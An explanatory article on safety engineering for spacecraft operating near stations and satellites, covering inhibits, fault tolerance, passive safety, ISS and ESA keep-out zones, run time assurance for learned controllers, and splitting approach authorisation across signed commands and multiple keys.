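# Hard-Wired Limits and Split Authorisation for Autonomous Spacecraft Near Stations, Satellites and Lunar Outposts

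## What are hard-wired limits on a spacecraft, and what are they meant to prevent?

A hard-wired limit on a spacecraft is a restriction that the main flight-control program cannot change, because it is enforced by a separate electrical circuit, a separate computer or, most weakly, a separate program on the same computer. Engineers fit such limits to vehicles that fly close to a crewed station, a working satellite or (in current plans) a base on the Moon. The limits guard against errors by the main program, its sensors or its operators when there is little time to correct them.

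Europe's Automated Transfer Vehicle was an uncrewed cargo ship that docked itself with the International Space Station. According to Nordic Space's *Rovsing A/S* (2002), a trade-press article from before the first flight, the ship had a mass of 20 tonnes and "could severely damage the ISS" if control failed during docking or departure. The station's own mass is roughly 400 tonnes. It orbits the Earth at about 28,000 km/h (Tech Briefs, *Docking System Enables Safe Rendezvous in Space*, 2019), but an arriving ship shares that speed, so only the difference matters. That difference is a few metres per second or less over the last kilometres, and a few centimetres per second at contact. At 1 metre per second, a 20-tonne ship carries 10 kilojoules of kinetic energy, as much as a 1.5-tonne car at 13 km/h. At 3 metres per second it carries nine times that, as much as the same car at nearly 40 km/h.

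Docking requires a spacecraft to aim at the object it must not damage, and the textbook *Automated Rendezvous and Docking of Spacecraft* describes it as a "planned collision". A docking port can absorb a gentle impact, but a solar panel or pressurised hull may not. Satellite Applications Catapult, a British space-technology centre, notes that a collision that destroys a solar panel can be catastrophic for both spacecraft, and that even a seemingly harmless bump can push both into unwanted orbits.

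### Relative motion and passive safety

A vehicle that fires its thrusters to speed up climbs into a longer, slower orbit and falls behind its target. One that brakes sinks into a lower orbit, gains on its target and passes underneath. According to the usual linear equations for motion near a circular orbit, a forward push of 10 centimetres per second at the station's altitude lifts a vehicle about 350 metres after half an orbit and leaves it about 1.7 kilometres behind after a full orbit, which takes about 93 minutes. A push straight up or down sends it round a loop and, in the ideal case, back to where it started. A firing that seems to open the distance can therefore close it again an hour later. The textbook's warning about deviations covers collisions "after one or more orbital revolutions" as well as direct ones.

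This is why engineers care so much about where a vehicle would drift if it went dead. Guffanti and D'Amico (2022), in *Passively-Safe and Robust Multi-Agent Optimal Control with Application to Distributed Space Systems*, compare the options. A spacecraft can compute a new path after something fails. It can keep an escape manoeuvre ready, which works as long as some control survives. Or its designers can choose a path in advance that stays clear with no control at all, and this last property is passive safety. Written for a minimum distance, their condition is

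$$d(t) \ge d_{\min} \quad \text{for all } t \in (t_i,\, t_i+T] \text{ and every failure time } t_i \in [t_0, t_f],$$

where $d(t)$ is the separation along the unpowered path that begins at $t_i$, and $T$ is how long the guarantee has to last. Checking it by brute force is expensive. An hour's approach sampled every ten seconds, with each unpowered path followed for a day at one-minute steps, comes to 518,400 checks. Guffanti and D'Amico cut this to one check per possible failure time by finding the worst moment on each unpowered path.

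The choice of $T$ matters because relative trajectories generally do not stay passively safe forever (Reesman and Rogers, 2018, *Getting in Your Space*). The station's rules require 24 hours of passive safety after a collision avoidance manoeuvre, a pre-planned firing that takes a vehicle away from what it is approaching. Guffanti and D'Amico trace passive safety to the Apollo rendezvous of the 1960s. Pairs of satellites such as TanDEM-X have since flown orbits that keep them apart vertically or sideways even when control or knowledge of the distance along the track fails.

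Passive safety can't protect the end of a docking, because the path has to meet the target. Thrusters are not much help there either, since their exhaust can cause damage when the two craft are about to touch, as Tech Briefs notes. Passive safety also covers only a vehicle that has lost its thrust. If a thruster fires at the wrong moment, it puts the vehicle on a new path that nobody has checked.

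### Inhibits and fault tolerance

The standard protection against a wrong firing is the inhibit, a break between an energy source and the device it would activate. For example, a thruster valve that opens only when current reaches it might have three switches in series on its wire. If any two fail closed, the third still keeps the valve shut. NASA's *Software Safety Guidebook* (2004) gives the same arrangement in a firing circuit as a way to tolerate two operator errors. Some inhibits are logical, meaning that a program blocks a command until a condition is true.

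Using several switches adds protection only if no single cause can close them all. If one program drives all three, one bug can close all three, which is the simplest example of a common-cause failure. NASA therefore has its analysts check that software does not compromise the independence of the inhibits. NASA's *SWE-134*, a set of design rules for critical software, forbids any single software event or action from starting an identified hazard and requires an operator to take at least two independent actions to override the software.

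Fault tolerance is the number of failures a system can suffer and still stay safe. Under NASA's *SSP 51721*, the station's safety requirements, that number depends on what is at stake:

- A catastrophic hazard could kill or disable someone, or cost the station or a crew-carrying vehicle (even an empty one). No two failures, no two operator errors and no combination of one of each may bring it about, so designers need three controls that NASA can verify.
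- A critical hazard could cost, for example, an uncrewed cargo ship, or a module that the station can survive without. No single failure or error may bring it about, and two controls are enough.

For some mechanisms, NASA does not require spares if it accepts a case that the part is robust, simple and well tested enough to count as one- or two-fault tolerant. NASA calls this "design for minimum risk". But the NASA guidebook describes a single computer as "inherently zero failure tolerant".

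### Functions that must work, and what counts as safe

Three switches in series guard against a thruster firing when it should not, but they also make it more likely to fail when it has to fire. If each switch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sticking open, the chance that at least one will block the thruster is about three in a thousand. Losing a thruster halfway through an escape may be as bad as having one fire at the wrong time. Engineers therefore distinguish between must-not-work and must-work functions. NASA's software safety analysis typically begins by identifying both, and the safety standard of the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety (IAASS, 2018) has a separate section heading for must-work functions. Near a station, the same thruster can easily involve both, because it must never push the vehicle towards the hull and must always be able to push it away.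 Extra paths to the valve make the thruster more likely to fire when needed, but also more likely to fire when it should not.

The same problem comes up with the safe state, the condition a system enters when something goes wrong. NASA's guidance on *SWE-134* defines it as a state that neutralises the hazards, and gives "disarmed", "power off" and "standby" as examples. But the older guidebook lists "shutting down is always safest" as a fallacy, because the computer may be the only means of monitoring or controlling several other hazards. If a spacecraft is drifting towards a station, for example, turning the power off is safe only if its current path will miss the station.

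For servicing satellites, which repair, refuel or move other satellites, the safe state is usually a path. *Safety in GNC systems design for In-Orbit Servicing during close proximity operations* (Comellini, Casu and colleagues, 2023) draws on European Space Agency guidelines in which an "Abort" command puts the vehicle on a passively safe trajectory. A milder command, "Cancel", is for an approach that can no longer succeed but endangers nobody. The guidelines also include a point of no return just before capture, after which continuing is safer than backing away.

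A vehicle can also be within every limit and still be unable to avoid breaking one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the constraint because it has not hit anything, but braking cannot prevent the crash. The paper therefore distinguishes the states that break no rule now from the smaller set of states from which the control system can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. A spacecraft that can brake at 0.02 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 1 metre per second and 100 metres from 2 metres per second ($v^2/2a$, ignoring orbital effects), so a limit has to trip before the spacecraft reaches the boundary.

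### Learned controllers

The argument for limits outside the main controller applies however that controller was made, but it is stronger when the controller is learned. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or simulated flights, not from rules written by engineers. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with thousands or millions of numbers that training adjusts.

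Testing cannot cover every situation such a controller may meet. Describing position, velocity, orientation and rotation relative to the target takes twelve numbers. Trying ten values for each gives a trillion starting conditions, which would take about 32 years to simulate at a thousand per second. Varying the lighting, fuel load or sensor health would add more. Hand-written code has just as many starting conditions, but an engineer can often read the code to see which ones it treats alike and test each group. A trained network offers no such grouping, and good behaviour at two neighbouring test points does not guarantee good behaviour between them.

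Flight hours alone can't show that a controller is safe enough either. Hobbs and colleagues cite the commercial aviation benchmark for an "extremely improbable" failure, a probability of one in a billion. If a controller flies $N$ hours without failing, the usual statistical rule puts its failure rate below $3/N$ per hour with 95% confidence, so showing a rate of one in a billion per hour would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. No hand-written program could pass that test through flight hours alone, so it has to rely on analysis of its rules, which is hard to do for a neural network.

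Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge notable efforts to prove neural networks safe directly, but find that the networks' complexity often rules out rigorous guarantees. They recommend using one controller to pursue performance and a separate mechanism, which they call run time assurance, to check its commands and change the unsafe ones. Verifying that mechanism does not get harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the verification each time they retrain the controller. This is a strong argument, but Hobbs and colleagues note that some confidence in the main controller is still necessary, and that a guarantee derived from a model of the vehicle fails when the real vehicle differs far enough from the model.

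### Three grades of separation

A safeguard has to sit somewhere, and its location decides which failures it can survive. NASA's guidebook suggests three grades.

The strongest hard-wired limit is a separate circuit with no program in it. NASA's examples include a hardwired timer, a sensor that directly triggers a safety switch and overrides the software, and hard stops on a robotic arm. A bug in the flight software cannot change any of these, but they suit only simple checks. The guidebook considers using logic gates to watch a computer's output for forbidden command words and shut the computer down when one appears, but dismisses this as nearly impossible in practice because thousands of words and commands travel over a standard data connection. A circuit can detect that a pressure is too high or that a valve has stayed open too long, but it generally takes a computer to work out the orbital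 mechanics of whether a particular firing will bring a vehicle into a station an hour later.

A separate computer running fixed code can watch the main one and step in when it finds a fault. The European cargo ship carried such a safety computer. Where the danger is a processor failure, NASA requires the safeguard to be on a different processor. This adds complexity, which can itself make software failures more likely, according to the guidebook.

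The weakest grade of safeguard is a separate program that shares a computer with the controller, behind a partition meant to keep other software out. NASA allows this where the danger is faulty software rather than a faulty processor. If the partition fails, an unimportant routine can lock up the computer or overwrite the safeguard's memory, so without an adequate partition NASA treats everything on that computer as safety-critical. A processor failure would disable both the controller and its safeguard.

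Much of what people call "hardware-level" protection belongs to the middle grade. It runs on separate hardware but is still software, so it can contain bugs and its programmers' wrong assumptions. Even a device that looks like a plain circuit may belong in this grade, because NASA counts firmware (programs stored in memory chips) and programmable logic as software. Limits described as "fixed" may also be stored in flash memory, which is rewritable. If the main controller can rewrite the limits held in a safety computer, those limits are not hard-wired.

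### Forbidding and allowing

A limit forbids an action once a measured quantity crosses a set value, regardless of what anyone wants at that moment. An action that needs permission is blocked until a person or a named check approves it. The guidelines that Comellini and colleagues describe use both for a keep-out zone, the volume around a protected object that a vehicle may not enter without permission. The servicing satellite waits outside for a "go" from the ground or from its own software. Once inside, it aborts automatically if its position, speed or orientation leaves a set band.

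When a permission does not arrive, the vehicle waits and somebody notices, but when a hard-wired limit stops working, flights look normal, possibly for years, until the limit is supposed to trip.

Operators can also waive approval steps in advance. Orbital Express, a 2007 American demonstration in which two satellites docked and transferred fuel, had "authority to proceed" points where the spacecraft stopped and waited for approval from the ground. According to Reesman and Rogers, operators could enforce all of these points, only the major ones, or none. At the most autonomous setting, the spacecraft could run several sequences in a row, potentially without any ground contact.

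## How do keep-out zones around a space station work?

A keep-out zone is a region that a spacecraft needs permission to enter. The International Space Station has two. The outer one, the approach ellipsoid, extends about 2 kilometres ahead of the station and 2 kilometres behind it, and is about 2 kilometres across. Inside it is the keep-out sphere, which has a radius of 200 metres. A visiting ship needs a "go" before it enters either zone, and inside the sphere it must stay in a corridor that leads to its port.

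These boundaries can't physically stop a ship, so one with a stuck thruster or a wrong position estimate will fly straight through. The zone protects the station only if someone or something responds, such as a crew member who sends an abort command, software on the ship that breaks off the approach, or a circuit that blocks the next firing until the "go" arrives.

### From Freedom's control zone to the approach ellipsoid

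In about 1991, when NASA was still planning a station called Freedom, Nader and Krishen's *Issues Associated with Establishing Control Zones for International Space Operations* described a "command and control zone" that would extend 37 kilometres ahead, behind, above and below the station, and 9 kilometres to each side. Ground controllers would have authority over an arriving vehicle until it crossed the boundary, when authority would pass to Freedom. The station's crew could "wave off" any cooperating vehicle and would steer uncrewed ones by remote control. If the radio link between Freedom and the vehicle failed, control would return to the ground.

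The size of a zone depended largely on how long a crew needed to notice a problem and respond. Freedom's planners wanted to track an arriving Space Shuttle for half an orbit, about 46 minutes, before its intercept manoeuvre. Zones weren't strictly necessary to provide this time, since the American and Soviet crews of the 1975 Apollo-Soyuz docking had managed with rules negotiated for that one flight. But a station receives visitors for decades, and Nader and Krishen expected standard rules to become cheaper than negotiating new ones each time.

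*From Where did the Visiting Vehicle Requirements Come* (Lane, 2015), a history from NASA's visiting-vehicle office, describes how the present rules developed. In the mid-1990s the European and Japanese space agencies proposed cargo ships for the International Space Station. NASA based its requirements for these ships on its flight experience and on older programmes, including a space tug that never flew. It also introduced the approach ellipsoid, which is about one-eighteenth as long as Freedom's zone.

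NASA also changed the division of work, deciding in 1994 that each visiting ship's own control centre could fly it. Around 1996 it decided that a new ship could go to the station on its first flight, so an unproven vehicle and team would have to prove themselves in steps during the approach. Nader and Krishen had already suggested that a proven autonomous vehicle might need only an abort command from the crew and no remote pilot, and the new cargo ships roughly followed that model.

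### One approach, from far rendezvous to contact

Far from the station, a ship finds its position by satellite navigation (GPS or its Russian counterpart, GLONASS), and ground stations also track the Russian ships. Each ship's own control centre is in charge. In 2015 Lane listed these as Toulouse for Europe's Automated Transfer Vehicle, Tsukuba for Japan's HTV cargo ship, Hawthorne in California for SpaceX's Dragon, Dulles in Virginia for the Cygnus cargo ship, and Moscow for Soyuz and Progress. For every ship except Soyuz and Progress, a NASA controller also calculates the rendezvous firings independently.

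During this phase the ship aims at a point offset from the station. Until it has permission to enter the ellipsoid, its path must be passively safe for 24 hours, meaning that it would stay outside the ellipsoid for that long without any further firings. If no "go" comes, the ship skips the next firing and coasts past, and nobody has to act quickly. Setting up the approach again takes more fuel and time.

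Joint operations start with the firing that takes the ship into the ellipsoid, which is the first authorisation gate where the station's side has the final say. The ship's control centre still sends its commands, but because a collision is now possible, one flight director must have final authority. As Lane puts it, "At some point the command structure must be unified". By this stage the ship has a direct radio link to the station and can compare its satellite-navigation readings with the station's. Errors that affect both receivers cancel out, so this "relative GPS" is far more accurate than either position alone.

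Inside the ellipsoid, the ship moves between waypoints where it can stop and wait. An unsigned online guide, *How to dock and undock with the ISS*, describes the sequence for Dragon. The first waypoint is 400 metres from the station, and Dragon may pass it without stopping if all its systems check out. Controllers then take a go/no-go poll, and Dragon moves round to a second waypoint 220 metres out, directly in front of the docking port. They poll again before it goes further.

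If no "go" comes at a hold point, the ship waits, and how easily it can do so depends on where it is. A ship 250 metres below the station is in a lower orbit and would naturally pull ahead. By the usual linear equations, it has to thrust upwards constantly to stay in place, which takes about 3.4 metres per second of speed change per hour. If its thrusters quit, it drops away, and half an orbit later it is 1,750 metres below the station. A ship directly ahead of or behind the station can wait with almost no thrust, but if its thrusters quit, it stays near the station and drifts according to whatever small speed it had left.

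One change at the keep-out sphere is in the sensors a ship uses. Relative GPS works down to about 200 metres from the station. Closer in, the station's structure blocks the signals, so the ship has to rely on lasers or cameras. Dragon also carries a thermal imager, and the Russian ships measure both distance and orientation by radio.

Ships also fly differently close to the station. Further out, a ship fires its thrusters, coasts and fires again, which works while errors are small compared with the distance. An error of 1 centimetre per second along the orbit grows to about 170 metres after one revolution. A ship several kilometres away has time to correct that, but a ship at 200 metres does not. For the last stretch, the ship therefore uses forced motion, thrusting repeatedly to hold a straight line down the corridor, and passive safety offers little protection on such a path.

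Early cargo Dragons approached the station from below and did not dock. Spaceflight Now's *Dragon rendezvous profile* lists hold points at 250, 30 and 10 metres, with the station's robotic arm capturing the ship at the last of these. At 250 metres the astronauts sent commands to check that they could make Dragon hold or abort, so the final "go" came only after the crew had shown that they could stop the ship. Without that "go", Dragon would hold or back away. The crew's abort command helps make the keep-out sphere enforceable in practice.

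The two requirements that Lane lists as the most discussed both concern this last stretch. They are a secondary measurement of distance and closing speed, and monitoring by the crew. They matter because a ship whose only distance sensor reads 60 metres when the true distance is 40 will pass every check that uses that sensor, including the check on whether it is inside its corridor.

Published accounts differ on the size of the sphere. The Planetary Society's *International Space Station approach zones* gives it as "200 meters wide", which would leave only about 45 metres beyond each end of the 109-metre station. Dragon's waypoint at 220 metres makes more sense if 200 metres is the radius.

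The sphere also applies to objects leaving the station. Crews release dozens of small satellites a year, and under NASA's *Jettison Policy Requirements* each must clear the sphere within one orbit, moving away the whole time it is inside. It must not return to the station's vicinity for at least 30 days, or 10 in the worst case, and analysts checking this may not assume that the station will move out of the way. Many of these satellites have no engine, so their compliance depends entirely on the direction and speed of release.

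### Why the ellipsoid has its size

Lane presents the size of the ellipsoid as a compromise. A larger ellipsoid gives more safety margin but takes up more space. Its size is also limited by radio range, because joint control cannot sensibly begin until the ship and station can communicate reliably. A smaller ellipsoid saves space but moves the handover of command closer to the point where the ship changes sensors, which is when controllers least want to be settling who is in charge. It also makes the safety case fragile, because a small change in the analysis could make an acceptable approach unacceptable.

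Engineers also can't study every path through the space around a station, so they define corridors and study those. A ship that leaves its corridor may not be about to hit anything, but it has entered a region where nobody has worked out what happens next. For a 20-tonne vehicle close to a crew, that is reason enough to stop. Within these bounds, each partner could design its own route in and out of the ellipsoid.

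Lane's considerations explain why the ellipsoid is a few kilometres long and not 200 metres or 70 kilometres, but they don't give a reason to choose 4 kilometres over 5. The figure depends on the radios, sensors and ships of the 1990s, and a station with different ones could reasonably choose a different length.

### European guidelines for uncrewed spacecraft

The European Space Agency (ESA) has adapted the scheme for satellite servicing, where no crew is at risk and the aim is to avoid creating debris. The second issue of its guidelines, which ESA (2023) dates to October 2021, defines two zones centred on the satellite being serviced (the client). According to Comellini and colleagues, the approach zone is usually a few kilometres in size and the keep-out zone around a hundred metres, though both depend on the mission.

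Each zone has an entry condition that matches what the servicing satellite will have to do inside:

- To enter the approach zone, it needs a reliable estimate of its position relative to the client. It may then follow any path, as long as it can abort or cancel, on its own or on command from the ground.
- To enter the keep-out zone, it needs control of its orientation as well as its position relative to the client, and it must come in through an approach corridor, generally a cone with its point at the client. The decision point is called "GO for Keep-Out-Zone".

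Inside the keep-out zone there are two nested corridors. If the satellite leaves the inner one, the approach corridor, it must at least cancel the approach. If it leaves the outer one, the abort corridor, it aborts automatically. It must still be able to abort after any single failure in its subsystems, which is less strict than NASA's two-failure rule for catastrophic hazards. The guidelines also treat decision points as moments in the mission timeline rather than fixed places, though a mission may have to schedule them outside a given zone.

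In *Safety in Mission and System Design for In-Orbit Servicing*, Comellini, Casu and colleagues (2024) simulated an example in which a satellite that received no "GO for AZ" (the approach zone) stayed out of the zone. When it received the "go" but then failed to make its braking burn, the outcome was mostly safe, with a very small number of borderline cases. Withholding permission protected the client better than passive safety did after permission was given, as the geometry would suggest.

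The third issue of the guidelines, from April 2024, also limits the chance of a collision with the client to below 1 in 10,000 over the mission. French space law limits the chance of a departure from the flight corridor that could lead to a collision. Its limits are much higher, at 1 in 100 per approach and 5 in 100 over the vehicle's life, but they are not directly comparable with the one in the guidelines.

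To check a design against the European limit, Comellini and colleagues calculate the probability of a collision using a fault tree, a diagram that combines the chances of individual failures. Suppose that critical equipment fails in 1 approach in 100, that the escape manoeuvre fails 1 time in 100, and that half of all failures leave the satellite on a collision path. Multiplying these gives a probability of 1 in 20,000, which is within the limit. If 5% of the equipment failures also disable the escape manoeuvre, the probability rises to about 1 in 3,400, which exceeds it. The method includes such common-cause failures, but they are hard to measure, and the result is only as accurate as the estimate of them.

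### Starlink's volumes around two stations

The zones described so far apply to invited visitors. Passing satellites are a different problem, because they cross a station's path at kilometres per second, too fast for any crew to react in time. SpaceX's Starlink satellites start in parking orbits at about 350 kilometres and climb to about 550, passing the heights of China's Tiangong station (about 380) and the International Space Station (about 420). They pass both stations' heights again when they descend after being retired.

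SpaceX's *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations* (2022) sets the same keep-out volume around both stations. A planned path is acceptable if it always satisfies

$$\left(\frac{R}{5}\right)^2+\left(\frac{T}{1000}\right)^2+\left(\frac{N}{40}\right)^2>1,$$

where $R$ is the difference in height from the station, $T$ the distance along its orbit and $N$ the distance to the side, all in kilometres. This ellipsoid has 100,000 times the volume of the one that governs visiting ships, and SpaceX adds further margin when it plans.

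The volume is so long because a station's position along its orbit is hard to predict weeks ahead. A station that raises its orbit by 1 kilometre falls about 9 kilometres further behind its predicted position with each revolution, and after a week it is more than 1,000 kilometres behind. SpaceX avoids the volume mainly by changing the day or hour at which satellites leave their parking orbit. Moving one satellite clear can take up to 17 hours. Moving a train of satellites clear of both stations can mean leaving up to a week early, so planning has to start several weeks ahead.

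SpaceX set this rule for itself and enforces it through its own planning software, which alerts operators when a path enters the volume. The company acknowledges that the method does not necessarily give large clearances if a Starlink satellite can no longer manoeuvre or strays from its plan, or if a station's engine burn fails or comes with too little notice. A safeguard would matter most in those cases, and other measures cover some of them. The satellites have an automatic collision avoidance system, and SpaceX usually releases them below both stations, so that any that do not work on release fall without crossing a station's orbit. The figures date from April 2022, and SpaceX may have changed them since.

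### Which rules are public

Much of the information about the International Space Station's keep-out zones is public. NASA's *Interface Definition Document (IDD) for International Space Station (ISS) Visiting Vehicles (VVs)* (2000) covers newly designed ships but not the Shuttle, Soyuz or Progress. NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* lists the later documents that commercial crew ships must comply with.

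Tiangong is harder to assess because China does not seem to have published an equivalent set of rules for visiting spacecraft, and so far only Chinese spacecraft have docked there. SpaceX's ellipsoid is a published keep-out volume around the station, but it binds only SpaceX.

NASA's *Commercial Low-Earth Orbit Destination (CLD) Concept of Operations* is a general plan for the commercial stations that the agency hopes to use next. The company that owns the station would manage the traffic, and its flight director would run the approach. NASA staff in the control room would give their own "go" or "no go" on behalf of government astronauts, equipment and objectives. For cargo ships, they expect to do so only when government astronauts are aboard. The plan is not itself a set of requirements, so the binding rules depend on separate NASA standards and on each contract.

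General standards are looser still. ISO's *Space systems — Rendezvous and Proximity Operations (RPO) and On Orbit Servicing (OOS)* (2022) sets out broad principles derived from robotic missions. ESA lets any country use its guidelines, sends the full text on request and is working them into Europe's common space standards. Reesman and Rogers's *In Your Space* argues that the United States should go further and specify keep-out criteria for the whole industry, modelled on the International Space Station's rules.

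These rules bind only those who accept them, through a contract, a licence or their own choice. No space treaty gives a station authority over the space around it. A visiting ship that ignores the ellipsoid can lose its permission to dock, but this penalty doesn't apply to passing satellites. According to *Rules on Safety Zones in International Law Applicable to Space Activities* (2022), keep-out zones were often proposed at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva from 1987 as a way to build confidence between states.

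## How can permission to enter be split so that no single party can grant it?

Keep-out zone rules specify where a vehicle needs a "go", but one careless operator, faulty program or stolen key could still be enough to produce it. Engineers therefore divide the permission among several switches, commands, people and keys, so that a single failure can't grant it. Each kind of division protects against different failures. For example, a switch can block a stray electrical signal, but it can't prevent an operator from closing it for a bad reason.

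### Switches and commands

In hardware, permission can be split by placing inhibits in series. For a radio transmitter that could cause a catastrophe, NASA's *SSP 51721* requires three independent inhibits and three controls. If the circuit runs on direct current, at least one inhibit must break the return wire, which carries current back to the source. That break would stop the current even if damaged insulation fed power into the circuit beyond the last switch on the supply side.

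If one switch fails closed, the fault is easy to miss while the other two stay open. The same rules therefore call for monitors on two of the three electrical inhibits wherever an accidental activation could be catastrophic. However, a monitor's sensing wire, if connected across an open switch, may let current bypass the switch.

Software opens and closes many of these switches, so the rules also cover commands. NASA counts a command as hazardous if it can remove an inhibit, switch on a dangerous system, reduce redundancy or create a hazardous condition, even if only in some situations. By that definition, a "go" that unblocks a firing towards a station is a hazardous command. No single command may create a hazard or weaken a control against an existing one.

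The usual way to satisfy this is to split an action into "arm" and "fire". "Arm" only removes one inhibit, and "fire" works only on a system that is already armed. Designers can let the arming lapse after a set time, so that a forgotten "arm" doesn't leave the system one command away from firing. NASA's *SWE-134* also requires software to check prerequisites before it executes a safety-critical command. For "fire", one prerequisite might be that the vehicle is at its hold point.

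A control centre can undo the split by putting "arm" and "fire" in one script, because a single click then sends both. NASA therefore allows a command string to remove at most one inhibit. It accepts strings of hazardous commands only if the centre can check each command before sending it.

The standard for the station's computers, *SSP 50038*, applies when a computer controls a hazard. EverySpec, an online library of standards, lists it as active and describes it as a minimum set of requirements. If several software controls guard against the same unwanted action, designers can keep the control paths separate, contain a computer fault so that it cannot spread, or make the computer fail into a safe condition.

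### Operators

Control centres that send hazardous commands to the station must be certified or send them through a certified centre. At a certified centre, an operator has to clear an extra guard before sending each hazardous command. NASA requires proof that no single inadvertent action or error by an operator could send one.

One person could meet that requirement by clearing the guard and then pressing "send". This protects against a slip of the hand, but someone who wrongly believes the vehicle is ready will also clear the guard. Two-person commanding addresses this by having one person prepare the command and another review and release it. But both people can be wrong, and NASA's rule for catastrophic hazards also covers two operator errors, so something else has to prevent the accident in that case. *SSP 51721* also ranks procedures of this kind as the least desirable way to control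 a hazard.

### Authenticating a command

A spacecraft receives its commands by radio, so it needs a way to verify who sent them. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on common data formats, has a link-security standard for this. Typically, the sender computes a short code from each block of data, a secret key and a running number, then transmits the code with the block. The spacecraft repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and rejects the block if the codes differ or the number is old. Without the running number, an attacker could record a genuine "go" and replay it during the next approach. The code does not have to cover the whole block. A draft of the standard (CCSDS, 2021) defines an "authentication payload" as the part to be authenticated, so anything outside it lacks this protection.

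Encryption hides a command but does not prove where it came from. With some ciphers, an attacker who cannot read a message can still flip chosen bits in it. NASA lists its *Space System Protection Standard* (NASA-STD-1006A, 2022) as active. According to *Empowering Space Missions with NASA-STD-1006A Compliance*, a page from wolfSSL, which sells encryption software, the standard requires encrypted commands and authentication for backups. The encryption must meet Level 1, the lowest of four levels in FIPS 140, the US government's standard for encryption products.

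For hazardous commands sent over the station's Ku-band radio link and local network, NASA's *SSP 51721* also calls for authentication of the user who started the command, as well as protection against replay and alteration. A link key alone shows that the sender holds the key, but not which person sent the command or whether anyone else agreed to it.

A shared key is also a weakness when the vehicle's own computer is under suspicion. The spacecraft and the control centre hold the same key, so any program on board that can read it can forge a command from the ground. Digital signatures avoid this because the control centre signs with a private key that never leaves it, and the spacecraft checks the signature with a public key that cannot be used to create one.

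### A vehicle at a hold point

Suppose that a cargo vehicle is waiting 250 metres from a station, 50 metres outside its keep-out sphere. To enter, it needs a signed "go" from its own control centre, another from the station's control centre, and a favourable on-board check of its position and health. (At the International Space Station, controllers decide by polls instead.)

Both centres sign the same short message, which names the vehicle, the gate, the attempt and a ten-minute window. A separate gate device on the vehicle holds both public keys and controls an inhibit that stops the thrusters from pushing the vehicle forward. The device checks that both signatures are valid, that the messages match and that the window is open. Then it checks that the vehicle is within 5 metres of its hold point and moving at less than 2 centimetres per second, and that its thrusters and sensors are healthy.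 If every check passes, the device removes the inhibit. If the window closes first, both centres have to sign again.

A thief who steals the ship centre's key can sign a "go", but the gate stays shut because the thief cannot produce the station's signature, and a recording of an old one would be for a different attempt. However, if the centre uses the same key for routine commands, the thief could waste the vehicle's fuel, call off the approach or upload new software. The Aerospace Corporation, an American non-profit research centre, notes in its catalogue of attacks that stolen authentication details are enough to command some spacecraft without going through a legitimate channel. The gate's public keys therefore need to be stored where routine commands cannot change them. Otherwise, the thief could replace the station's public key with a new one and sign both messages.

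An operator at the ship's centre who signs too early, or for the wrong vehicle, cannot open the gate alone either. The mistake can become dangerous if a controller at the station's centre sees that the ship's team has approved and takes that as a reason to sign. To reduce this risk, the centres could decide without seeing each other's answers, but controllers would then have less chance to catch errors by talking to each other.

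A faulty controller on the vehicle can fire the thrusters without permission, even though it can't sign anything. Accelerating at 0.02 metres per second squared, and ignoring orbital effects, the vehicle would cover the 50 metres to the sphere in about 71 seconds. The gate device therefore needs its own inhibit. The inhibit has to block some firings and still allow those that hold the vehicle in place or take it away, which is much harder than opening a switch.

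The controller can also get permission by reporting a wrong position. If the vehicle is 215 metres from the station but its controller reports 250, both centres may sign in good faith, and an on-board check that uses the same number will pass too.

*Before the Thruster Fires*, an untested, self-published proposal, resembles the gate device. Hardware would make the final check before a command was executed, even if the signature was valid. That would help against a stolen key, but hardware that relied on the wrong position would still let the vehicle through.

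### What makes two approvals independent

Three approvals that rest on one wrong measurement count as one. A signature protects a message from alteration after somebody signs it, but has no bearing on whether the message was true. Two approvals are independent only to the extent that no single error or theft can affect both, which depends on several kinds of separation:

- Different people should decide, each looking at the evidence and not just at the other's answer. It helps if they work for different organisations, because a delay that embarrasses one may not matter to the other.
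- The keys should be in different places, under the control of different staff. A single break-in can take two keys from one server.
- The messages should travel over different links. NASA describes the station's Ku-band and network path as "zero fault tolerant", so one failure there could block every approval that uses it.
- At least one approver should have a measurement that did not come from the vehicle, such as a range measured from the station. NASA's requirement for a second measurement of distance and closing speed helps here only if the two sensors do not share a fault.
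- Different code should process the measurements. Two programs that use the same library to convert units or combine sensor readings will make the same mistake.

The separation has to continue inside the vehicle. The Aerospace Corporation recommends enforced partitions between mission-critical functions and everything else. NASA's *AerLock* (2026) describes a library for the agency's reusable flight software that seals each message one on-board program sends to another, so that the receiver can verify it. When something looks wrong, the system can drop the message, raise an alert, log the event or fall back to reduced operation. Southwest Research Institute is researching how to authenticate every message, user and device in flight software, including how much this slows small on-board computers.

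These measures make it harder for one program to impersonate another, but they do not help when the program authorised to report the position reports it wrongly. *AerLock* also manages security policy through one central program. This makes the settings easier to control, but a fault in that program could affect messages throughout the vehicle.

### How many parties it should take

Entry should require every party's agreement, but any one party should be able to stop the approach. If the ship's centre, the station's centre or the crew sees something wrong, waiting for the others to agree could leave too little time to stop. The crew's abort command is valuable for this reason and because the crew can judge the approach through a window, without relying on the ship's telemetry.

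An abort still fires thrusters near a station, so the command cannot be open to anyone with a transmitter. But each added layer of authentication could fail when the crew needs the command to work. NASA does not allow any must-work function to depend on the Ku-band and network path, because a single failure or a flood of traffic could block commands. An abort is a must-work function, so it needs a more dependable route.

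Requiring every key for entry has a similar weakness, since one lost key blocks the approach. A k-of-n signature scheme gives out *n* keys and accepts any *k* of them. Suppose that each key has a 1% chance of being in the wrong hands and a separate 1% chance of being unavailable, and that these events are independent:

| Keys required | Chance that thieves could grant entry | Chance that the rightful holders could not |
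|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 34 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 1 of 2 from each centre | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 5,000 |

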